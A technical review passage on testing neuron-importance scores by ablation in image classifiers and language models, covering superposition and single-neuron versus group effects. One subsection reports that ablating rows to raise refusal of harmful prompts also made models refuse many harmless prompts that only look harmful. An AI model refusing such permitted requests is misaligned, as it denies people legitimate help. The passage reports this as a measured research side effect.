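A score is faithful if removing the neurons it ranks high damages the network more than removing the neurons it ranks low. Researchers test this by removing neurons and comparing the measured damage with the ranking. Some scores correctly predict the damage from removing large groups of neurons. Others do no better than a random ranking, and a score that works in one kind of network can fail in another.

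### Selective neurons in image classifiers

Early studies of image classifiers focused heavily on "cat neurons", which respond to pictures of cats and little else. In 2018 it was still unclear whether such neurons matter more to a network than neurons with no obvious preference. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three networks: a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They computed the class selectivity of each hidden unit or channel, then set its activation to zero on every image and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

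If selective neurons mattered more, ranking neurons by selectivity and by the damage from removing them would give similar orders. Spearman's correlation measures this agreement, from 1 when two rankings are identical to −1 when one reverses the other, and is about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.095 on the digits and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where removing a more selective channel tended to do less damage.

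Depth could explain part of the CIFAR-10 figure, because selectivity rises towards the output while removing neurons near the input does more harm. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation within each layer. The early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and the later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information predicted damage no better than selectivity did. Morcos and Barrett concluded that easily interpreted neurons, such as those that respond mainly to cats, were no more important than neurons whose activity is hard to interpret.

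The same experiments compared networks that memorise with networks that learn general patterns. Morcos and colleagues made networks memorise by shuffling some or all of the training labels, since nothing in an image predicts a shuffled label. They then removed neurons in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on the original labels.

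Ordinary training produced the same pattern. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on unmodified CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy as neurons were removed than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues also trained 192 networks with varied training settings, plotted each network's accuracy against the number of neurons removed, and computed the area under the curve. This area had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

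These results describe whole networks and don't show whether any particular neuron memorises. The order of removal was random, so the results don't test an importance ranking. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and Morcos and colleagues named shifted test data as a question for future research.

### Damage to single classes

Removing a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing average accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the damage separately for each class. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%,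 but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

Both results are possible because each class has only 200 of the 73,000 validation images. A 0.2-point drop in overall accuracy means about 146 fewer images classified correctly, and the youth hostel and bedroom classes alone account for a loss of about 76.

For more than half of the channels in the same layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. However, the largest of the 365 class drops will usually be above zero by chance, even for a channel with no special role. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared channels with random directions. They rotated the layer's activations into a random set of axes, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. Removing a channel lowered accuracy on the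 worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did.

They also removed channels in groups, each time choosing the channel whose removal would lower a given class's accuracy most. Removing five channels this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random channels had a negligible effect. Some of this difference arises because they chose channels using the same accuracy that the experiment reports, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop of 28 points.

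In the Places AlexNet, removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class each removal hurt most. Selectivity therefore predicts a removal's largest effect on a single class reasonably well, but predicts its overall effect poorly. This difference resolves much of the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues.

The size of a channel's incoming weights did better because it predicted both kinds of damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that incoming weights indicate a unit's importance, and that some units matter for most classes, some for only a few and some for none.

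Studies of spurious features involve a similar choice between average and group-level damage. If removing one channel from a Waterbirds classifier ruined its accuracy only on waterbirds on land, average accuracy would barely change. A score that perfectly predicted average damage would therefore rank the channel low.

### An audit of seven scores in language models

Eswar and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test of this kind. They audited seven ways of scoring the rows of a language model's weight matrices:

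- **Random:** a random number for each row.
- **Weight magnitude:** the average absolute weight in the row.
- **Mean activation:** the average absolute output of the row.
- **Wanda:** the row's absolute weights, each multiplied by the typical size of its input and then added up.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):** a method that starts from the model's output and passes credit backwards through the layers.
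- **Integrated gradients:** the path method, with a baseline of zero and 16 steps.
- **Consensus-2:** the average of a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients.

The five models were Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and three sizes of LLaMA (3.1-8B, 3.2-3B and 3.2-1B). The last part of each name gives the approximate number of weights in billions. For each model and score, the test had four steps:

1. Score every row, using 128 short passages from Wikipedia articles where the method needs data.
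2. Pool the rows of all layers into one ranking.
3. Set the lowest-ranked rows to zero, without any retraining, and measure the model's perplexity on other passages.
4. Start again from the intact model and do the same with the highest-ranked rows.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

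A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A faithful score should give a low perplexity after the low-ranked rows are gone and a high one after the high-ranked rows are gone. Eswar and colleagues call the difference the validity gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{highest rows removed}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{lowest rows removed}} .$$

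They also measured rank stability, the Spearman correlation between a row's scores computed from 8 passages and from all 128. People often use stability as a cheap check that a score is reliable. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6, and removing 30% of its rows gave these results:

| Score | Rank stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
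| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 |
| Weight magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 976,135 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus-2 | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 1,540,000 |

A reproducible ranking can still be wrong. Wanda produced almost exactly the same ranking from 8 passages as from 128, yet removing the rows it ranked least important destroyed the model's performance. Integrated gradients was less stable but far more accurate. Wanda is stable because the weights are fixed and the typical size of each input changes little between samples, but neither fact is related to a row's effect on the output. On this model, Wanda's scores had a correlation of −0.58 with those of integrated gradients,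 so the two methods tended to rank rows in opposite orders.

The column for the lowest-ranked rows is much more informative than the gap column, because it is the only one where some of the models still work. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000. Every figure in the column for the highest-ranked rows is above that, including the one for random rows. All of these models have collapsed, so the difference between a perplexity of 930,000 and one of 8 million means little. LRP does six times as well as integrated gradients when measured by the gap, even though removing the rows LRP ranked as unimportant did over eight times as much damage.

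Even with the best scores, removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows damaged the model. When integrated gradients was used to rank the rows, perplexity rose ninefold and average accuracy on eight question-answering and language tasks fell from 67.1% to 38.3%. A collapsed model scores around 30%. With 10% of rows removed, accuracy was 58.4%.

How the scores rank against each other also depends on the model and on the fraction removed. On Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of rows with the lowest Wanda scores left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the lowest 10% under integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. At 15% the result reversed, with a perplexity of about 15,100 for Wanda and 69.0 for integrated gradients.

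Weight magnitude had predicted damage in AlexNet but did no better than random selection here. The two settings differ in many ways, including the architecture, the type of unit and the pooling of all layers into one ranking, so the audit does not show why the results differ. A score's success in one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another. The result for Wanda applies only to the version adapted here to whole rows.

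### Choosing layers and choosing rows

A score can do well by choosing the right layers, even if its choice of rows within each layer is no better than chance. LRP and integrated gradients gave their highest scores to rows in early and middle layers, while weight magnitude and Wanda gave theirs to rows in late layers. Removing Wanda's lowest-ranked rows therefore removes many rows from the layers where LRP and integrated gradients gave their highest scores.

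Eswar and colleagues used a layer-matched control to separate the effect of which layers rows are removed from and the effect of which rows are removed within each layer. They counted the rows removed from each layer using a score, then removed the same number from each layer at random. If random removal does as little damage as removal by score, the score's success comes from how the removed rows are distributed across layers.

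| Selection of 30% of rows | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random across the whole model | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 229 |
| Random, in the layers chosen by integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random, in the layers chosen by LRP | 459 | 649 |

Integrated gradients passes this test on both models. Its choice of layers accounts for most of the improvement over random selection, and its choice of rows lowers perplexity by a further factor of about 13. LRP does not pass, because removing random rows in the same layers did slightly less damage than removing the rows LRP chose. At this fraction, its advantage over random selection therefore comes entirely from its choice of layers. Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with Consensus-2, which beats both controls, but do not discuss the result for LRP.

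The control covered only LRP and integrated gradients. Wanda could therefore have failed because rows were compared across layers whose weights and inputs differ in scale, and its ranking within each layer might be better than the table suggests.

A control needs more than one random selection. Removing the 5% of rows with the lowest random scores from LLaMA-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 5,647, averaged over three seeds, while removing the 5% with the highest gave 101, even though both were random selections of the same size.

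### Two lists of rows for the same behaviour

Predicting text well involves much of the model, so finding rows that control one specific behaviour is a harder test of a score. Eswar and colleagues used the scores to make instruction-following models refuse harmful requests more often. They took pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on similar subjects and scored each row by how much it favoured words that begin a compliant answer over words that begin a refusal. They then selected rows that favoured compliance more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, penalising rows that matter to ordinary text, and set the selected rows to zero.

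The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of harmful prompts about hate. Removing rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or Consensus-2 raised refusal to between 82% and 95% on hate and crime, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Removing rows chosen by mean activation instead lowered refusal on hate to 12.4%.

Here LRP clearly beats its layer-matched control, for which Eswar and colleagues averaged three random selections:

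| Category of prompt | Rows set to zero | Refusal, rows chosen by LRP | Refusal, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

LRP can therefore be no better than chance at choosing rows within a layer for one purpose and much better than chance for another. A score's faithfulness depends on the output it explains, so researchers have to test it again for each new target.

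The edits also changed more than refusal. In the hate and crime categories, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. In the medical and legal categories, maths accuracy dropped to about zero. The control shows that damage alone does not cause refusal, but not that the chosen rows affect only refusal.

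LRP and integrated gradients produced this behaviour through largely different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% under each method and found that only 3% to 6% of the rows on each list were also on the other, in every category and in all four models they edited. Unrelated random lists would share about 0.5%. Each list is enough to install refusal, so the experiment gives no reason to treat either as the model's single mechanism. A researcher who had used only one method could have missed this and called its list "the refusal rows".

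### Matryoshka Attribution on a public benchmark

The audit removes rows and tests whether this harms the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark instead keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the value of every other component with its value on a second input that has a different answer. If the ranking is good, the model should still give the original answer when very few components are kept.

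The benchmark measures this by the difference between the model's evidence for the original answer and for the alternative. Let $d(k)$ be this difference with the top $k$ of $n$ components kept. Then

$$\mathrm{Faith}(k) = \frac{d(k) - d(0)}{d(n) - d(0)},$$

averaged over pairs of inputs. For example, if the difference is 4 in the intact model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 with the top 1% kept, the value at 1% is 6/8, or 0.75. The benchmark's main score is the area under this curve as the share of components kept goes from 0.1% to 100%.

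Arora and colleagues lead the public ranking with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry, but their result is for connections between components, not for neurons. It is also strange to count 5.6 as a success, because a set that reproduced the intact model exactly at every size would score about 1. A score far above 1 means that the partial model favours the original answer much more strongly than the intact model does, perhaps because the missing components would have lowered the model's preference for that answer.

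Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and add a measure they call compactness. It counts how often the partial model still prefers the original answer, and gives more weight to small sets. A partial model does not score higher for preferring that answer more strongly than the full model does.

The neuron experiments, which gave each neuron a separate score at each token, tested Llama-3.1-8B on an extended set of tasks that included arithmetic and subject-verb agreement. Matryoshka Attribution had a higher main score than gradient times activation, integrated gradients and the other methods tested. Integrated gradients was much closer on compactness, where Matryoshka Attribution was ahead or slightly behind depending on the type of component. Matryoshka Attribution could overtake it for every type of component if training drew small budgets more often, but this would lower the main score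 somewhat. Learning a ranking therefore works better at this task than computing one from gradients, but the margin depends heavily on the measure.

The comparison with one-at-a-time interventions covers only components larger than neurons. Arora and colleagues replaced whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time, ranked them by the effect, and found that Matryoshka Attribution did significantly better than this ranking on the main score. This is consistent with the example of the redundant pair in the four-neuron network, because individual effects do not determine the best set to keep. The two rankings were still fairly similar. Weaker gradient methods agreed with both on the attention heads and differed mainly on the feed-forward blocks.

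The benchmark does not include one-at-a-time interventions on neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward hidden units, and each would need its own run at every token. The benchmark therefore shows which neuron rankings best preserve an answer, but it does not directly measure what each neuron does.

### Large weights in image classifiers

Many pruning methods delete small weights on the assumption that large ones matter more. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, using CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes. They make clear that, despite the title, they study individual weights, and that deleting one weight is not the same as removing a whole neuron, which usually has many weights.

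First they deleted weights one at a time and ranked them by the change in accuracy. At most about 25% of the top tenth by this measure were also in the top tenth by size. Unrelated rankings would share 10%, so size is somewhat informative but misses most of the weights that matter individually. Chen and colleagues warn that deleting one weight from a large network has an effect close to noise, which makes the accuracy ranking unreliable. This noise would lower the overlap even if size were a good guide.

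Changing many weights at once gave a much clearer result. Chen and colleagues divided the weights into ten groups by size and added the same small constant to every weight in one group. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 45.2 points, the next tenth by 14.7 and the smallest tenth by 1.3. Changing a random tenth lowered it by 6.3. Multiplying or dividing the weights produced even larger contrasts, but the additive test is fairer because those operations change large weights more than small ones.

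The order was less regular when Chen and colleagues subtracted a constant from weights in the same kind of network trained on Mini-ImageNet. The drop was 21.4 points for each of three groups of small weights, compared with 15.7 points for the largest tenth. They report no variance estimates, so it's hard to know how seriously to take such exceptions.

Chen and colleagues also set groups of weights to zero and retrained the rest for 20 rounds. Networks did not recover from losing the largest tenth of their weights. When that tenth was split into narrower bands, nearly all of the lasting damage in the two larger networks came from a band around the top 0.1%. Those two networks almost fully recovered from losing any one of the other bands, so most weights in the top tenth were replaceable after retraining.

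### From large sets to single neurons

The experiments show that the best scores can rank large sets usefully, but these sets are far larger than the short lists people use to explain robustness. The smallest removal in the audit's perplexity test was 5% of rows, or 68,813 rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B. If a score wrongly placed twenty essential rows in the middle of the ranking, the results at 5% might hardly change. On a ten-token prompt, the smallest set in the benchmark's main score contains about 4,600 neuron-token pairs.

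Good performance on such sets does not show that the twenty highest-scoring neurons are the right twenty. Zhou and colleagues found large effects from single neurons, but they measured these by removing each neuron rather than relying on a score. In large networks, many single-neuron effects may also be too small to distinguish from noise.

The lack of tests on shifted data is an even larger omission. Eswar and colleagues came closest when they recomputed the scores from C4, a collection of web pages, and again tested the removals on Wikipedia text. With 30% of rows removed from LLaMA-3.1-8B, switching the scoring text to C4 raised perplexity from 98 to 206 for integrated gradients and from 66 to 85 for Consensus-2, but lowered it from 830 to 732 for LRP. The rankings therefore transfer fairly well between two kinds of ordinary English text. But because all the removals were tested on Wikipedia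 text, the results can't show whether a row matters more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, which is what a claim about robustness depends on.

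## Distributed representation and the limits of scoring one neuron

A ranking of neurons is useful only if individual neurons do separate parts of the network's computation. Suppose a bird classifier represents water in the background as a pattern across a hundred channels. Each channel alone then has only a small effect, and even a perfectly accurate ranking won't show that the channels together detect water.

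### Distributed, polysemantic and superposed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give. In their account each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the layer's activations are

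$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i .$$

A feature has a neuron to itself if $W_i$ has one non-zero entry and no other feature uses that entry. Three terms describe departures from this arrangement:

- A **distributed representation** carries information in a pattern over many neurons, each of which takes part in carrying several features.
- A **polysemantic neuron** responds to several unrelated features.
- **Superposition** means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions cannot all be at right angles.

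A layer of 100 neurons can show these in different combinations:

| What the 100 neurons carry | Distributed | Polysemantic | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features, one per neuron | no | no | no |
| 100 features, each spread over all the neurons | yes | yes | no |
| 200 features, two per neuron | no | yes | yes |
| 1,000 features, each spread over all the neurons | yes | yes | yes |

The third row comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), where each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Single-neuron scores work well here if the test data contain only one kind of text, but on a mixture, a neuron's score combines two unrelated features. The second row shows why a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists two further ways polysemantic neurons can arise without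 superposition, one of which is that the network represents features non-linearly.

Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, stored as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

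In a pair of opposites, feature A adds to a number and feature B subtracts from it. If only A is present, at strength 1, the network computes 1 for A and −1 for B, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. If both are present at strength 1, they cancel and both outputs are 0. If each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only 4%.

Which features can share dimensions with little added training loss therefore depends on which ones occur together in training. Waterbirds on land are rare in the Waterbirds training set, so a network could store "waterbird" and "land" in nearly opposite directions with little added loss. It could then fail to detect either feature on the test set, where the combination is common. That failure would come from the angle between the two directions rather than from any single neuron. The toy model allows this, but it is not evidence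 that real bird classifiers do it.

### Removing one neuron out of a hundred

To work through the second row of the table, let each feature's direction have 100 entries, all either 0.1 or −0.1, so that its length is 1. We can choose 100 such directions that are all at right angles to each other. The next layer computes the strength of "water" by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the water direction and adding the products.

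If water is the only feature present in an image, with strength 1, each neuron contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the reading is 1. Setting one neuron to zero lowers the reading by 1%, to 0.99.

The same neuron also contributes to the other 99 readings. Each of those was 0 because 50 contributions of 0.01 balanced 50 of −0.01. Ablating the neuron weakens "water" by 1% and also gives each of the 99 features that are not in the image a false reading of 0.01 or −0.01.

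The neuron's effect on "water" also depends on what else the image contains. If a yellow beak is also present at strength 1 and the two features have the same sign on this neuron, its activation doubles and removing the neuron lowers the water reading by 0.02. If they have opposite signs, its activation is already 0, so removing the neuron has no effect.

Now suppose the output is the water reading plus 0.05 times a minor feature that has a neuron to itself. By single ablation the minor feature's neuron scores 0.05 and each water neuron scores 0.01, so the minor feature ranks first although water has twenty times its influence. Every score in this ranking is correct. If the classifier only checks whether the water reading exceeds 0.5, no single removal changes its answer, and 50 of the hundred neurons have to go before it does. (Backup neurons, or later layers that compensate, would make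 the single effects smaller still.)

### Whether the neuron axes are special

In a purely linear layer, single-neuron scores are arbitrary. Let $h = Ax$ be the activations and $y = Bh$ the output. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$h' = MAx, \qquad y = BM^{-1}h'$$

defines a network with different neurons and exactly the same output on every input. Elhage and colleagues make this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model.

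For example, let the output be $y = h_1$, and let an image give $h = (1, 0)$. Removing the first neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing the second does nothing. Suppose we rotate the activations by 45 degrees and rotate the weights to match. The activations and output weights are then both about (0.71, 0.71), and the output is still 1, but removing either neuron lowers it to 0.5. The two versions give the same output for every input, although the first has a single essential neuron and the second has two equally important ones. If $M$ also stretches the axes, the two neurons' contributions can be 2 and −1.

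Real hidden layers, however, are not linear. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs and then rotating its outputs back can change the result. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. These include hidden units of feed-forward layers and channels of convolutional layers, but not coordinates of the residual stream.

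Even with a ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's mean activation rises tenfold and its outgoing weights fall tenfold, so scores based on either one alone change. The effect of setting the neuron to zero stays the same.

The objection therefore shows that removing a neuron from a hidden layer has a well-defined effect, but not that features line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues describe a privileged basis as encouraging this alignment and superposition as working against it.

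Experiments suggest that the incentive has a large effect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for the smallest sets of units that could account for subject-verb agreement. The sets they found among the hidden units of the feed-forward layers were about 100 times smaller than those they found among the coordinates of the layers' outputs, which are a linear function of the hidden units.

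In image classifiers such as AlexNet, neurons seem to be better units of analysis than random directions in activation space, but worse than directions chosen from the data. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a channel hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations on two measures, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret.

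### Single-neuron effects in reasoning models

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured the size of single-neuron effects in small language models that solve school maths problems by writing out their reasoning. A neuron here is a hidden unit of a gated feed-forward layer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models in the study, has 250,880 of them. Mishra removed neurons in groups of different sizes and recorded how much the model's loss rose on the tokens of its written reasoning.

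Any such measurement has a floor, the smallest effect distinguishable from numerical or sampling noise. Mishra estimated a floor of $1.0\times10^{-4}$ using a sham change about as large as a rounding error. The median effect of a single neuron was $2.4\times10^{-5}$, about a quarter of that floor.

If those small effects are real, they should reappear on fresh data. Mishra split the maths problems into two halves, scored the same units on each half, and measured split-half agreement as the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

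| Neurons removed together | Split-half agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Agreement stayed above 0.8 for groups of more than 100 neurons. The effects also rose above the measurement floor at about 100 neurons, so Mishra takes that as the smallest group whose importance one can measure reliably. More data or higher numerical precision would lower the floor, so this number should not be applied to other set-ups.

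Mishra also compared the effect of removing a whole group of neurons with the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, for 50 groups of 100 neurons. The sum was negative in all 50 groups, as if removing each neuron alone had slightly improved the model. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them, so the two measures had opposite signs in those groups. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

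Mishra calls this cancellation, which can mean two different things. Suppose removing four neurons one at a time changes the loss by +5, −4, +3 and −3. If the effects add up, removing all four changes the loss by +1. The group effect is smaller than any of the individual effects, but their sum still predicts it correctly.

A reversed sign requires an interaction between the neurons. Let the loss be the squared distance between $h_1 + h_2$ and a target of 1.2, with both activations at 1:

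| Neurons removed | $h_1+h_2$ | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.64 | – |
| Either one | 1 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| Both | 0 | 1.44 | +0.80 |

Together the two neurons overshoot the target, so removing either one helps but removing both does harm. The effects of removing each neuron alone add up to −1.20, while the effect of removing both is +0.80. A researcher who trusted the single-neuron scores would delete both, expecting an improvement.

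A small measurement offset shared by every single-neuron run could also explain Mishra's result. If the offset were $-2\times10^{-5}$, for example, adding up 100 runs would produce −0.002, while a group run would contain the offset only once. This could make all 50 sums negative without any interaction between neurons, whereas random noise would have made some positive and some negative. Since the single effects are below the floor, we can't rule this out from the published figures.

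It is also unclear to what extent the single-neuron figures come from real ablations. Mishra describes ablating neurons but later says the figures were produced with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate. The ranking from attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation and failed the study's own validation test, so Mishra draws conclusions only about groups.

Scores that mean little for single neurons can still identify important groups. Removing the top 1% of neurons by score raised the loss by 0.70, compared with 0.007 to 0.085 for random groups. Mishra then tried to isolate neurons specific to reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance on a matched baseline. Removing the top 1% by this adjusted score raised the loss by only 0.42, so the adjusted score was worse than the plain one at identifying neurons the model needs for reasoning. Searching for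 "robustness neurons" by subtracting importance on ordinary images from importance on unusual ones could have the same problem, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either.

The study has one author, and its neuron results come from one family of small models on arithmetic problems. The median could also stay below the floor even if thousands of the 250,880 neurons had large, repeatable effects.

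### Behaviours that depend on few neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues found such neurons by asking a narrower question, whether Llama-3.1-8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They also tested three harder kinds of sentence. For each of the four kinds, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences. Then, on 40 other pairs, they kept the top-ranked neurons and replaced each remaining neuron's activation with its mean. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing only those 200 removed almost all of it.

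They also found a single neuron with a clear role. They multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas).

This is compatible with Mishra's measurements. Mishra averaged the loss over long written solutions, so a neuron that raised the loss by 0.02 on one token in a thousand would change the average by only $2\times10^{-5}$. Arora, Wu and colleagues measured the effect at the one word that matters, without averaging over other words.

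Other studies find that disabling a handful of units can make a whole model fail. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking as few as four neurons in the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7b, which answers questions about images, can make its output repetitive or empty. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found small sets of critical units in 21 language models. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set the top ones to zero one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

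In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking four units together raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million. Masking any three of them raised it to at most 24.9, and masking any one raised it to at most 18.5. If the four individual effects on the loss had added up, perplexity would have been about 19.6. Here the single-unit scores greatly understate the group's effect.

Most of these units are in the down-projection, the matrix that writes a feed-forward layer's result into the residual stream, so they are not hidden units. The rotation argument gives no reason to expect their axes to matter. Training can evidently make particular coordinates important even where the architecture does not single them out. But a total collapse tells us little about what the units do, because setting a large, nearly constant activation to zero could cause one even if the unit carried no information about the input.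 Qin and colleagues repeated the test at higher numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors as the cause but not this possibility.

### Rosetta neurons

A neuron whose role is an accident of how one network arranged its features should have no counterpart in a separately trained network. To find neurons that do have counterparts, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran two language models on the same 10 million or so tokens and computed the correlation between every hidden unit in one and every hidden unit in the other. They call two units Rosetta neurons if each is the other's closest match.

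To test whether these neurons matter, Dravid and colleagues set all 2,672 Rosetta neurons in Pythia-160M to zero, which is 7% of the model's 36,864 hidden units. As a control, they removed five random samples of 2,672 other neurons, matched by layer. Removing the Rosetta neurons made perplexity much worse, out of proportion to their number.

The control matches neurons by layer but not by activity, and setting a very active neuron to zero is a bigger change than doing the same to a less active one. The experiment also removes thousands of neurons at once, so it shows that they matter as a group but not whether any single neuron matters.

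Individual Rosetta neurons can be very selective. Dravid and colleagues used one neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. It had an F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. Another neuron from the same layer, which also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model, scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. This test shows what the first neuron detects, but not whether the model relies on it.

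To explain why some features get a clean neuron and others don't, Dravid and colleagues give each feature an isolation score. For feature $r$ in neuron $j$ it is

$$s_{jr} = \frac{\text{variance in neuron } j \text{ due to feature } r}{\text{variance in neuron } j \text{ due to everything else}},$$

and $s_r$ is the highest value over all neurons. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of its best neuron's variance. They assume that the importance of the $r$-th most important feature falls off as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, that isolating a feature has diminishing returns, and that the total isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons $N$. The best allocation is then

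$$s_r = \max\!\Big(0,\ \Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta} - 1\Big), \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 100$, the 10th feature has an isolation score of 99 and the 50th has a score of 3. Features beyond the 100th have no neuron of their own, and the network can represent them only as patterns over many neurons. A network with 100 times as many neurons would isolate ten times as many features, so a smaller share of its neurons would be clean. Consistent with this, the measured number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as $N^{0.5}$ to $N^{0.7}$ in language models of up to 30 billion weights and vision models of up to 5 billion.

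If this theory is right, single neurons are most informative about common, important features. In a Waterbirds classifier, the "water" feature helps classify thousands of training images and could well have its own channel. Whatever the network learned from the 56 waterbirds on land is more likely to be spread across several channels.

### Choosing a neuron, a group or a direction

Researchers tried grouping neurons in image classifiers before most of this work on language models. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units of each layer into 16 equal-sized groups, based on how much more strongly each unit responded to a chosen class than to others and how active it was overall. They then set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

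In all four networks that Hayne and colleagues tested, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the class ranking. A simple classifier could also recognise the chosen class from groups that responded much more weakly to it than to other classes, but removing those groups did no harm. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found selectivity a weak guide because those studies averaged over active and inactive units. Part of the effect of activity may come from the method, since zeroing a strongly active unit changes the next layer's input more than zeroing a weakly active one.

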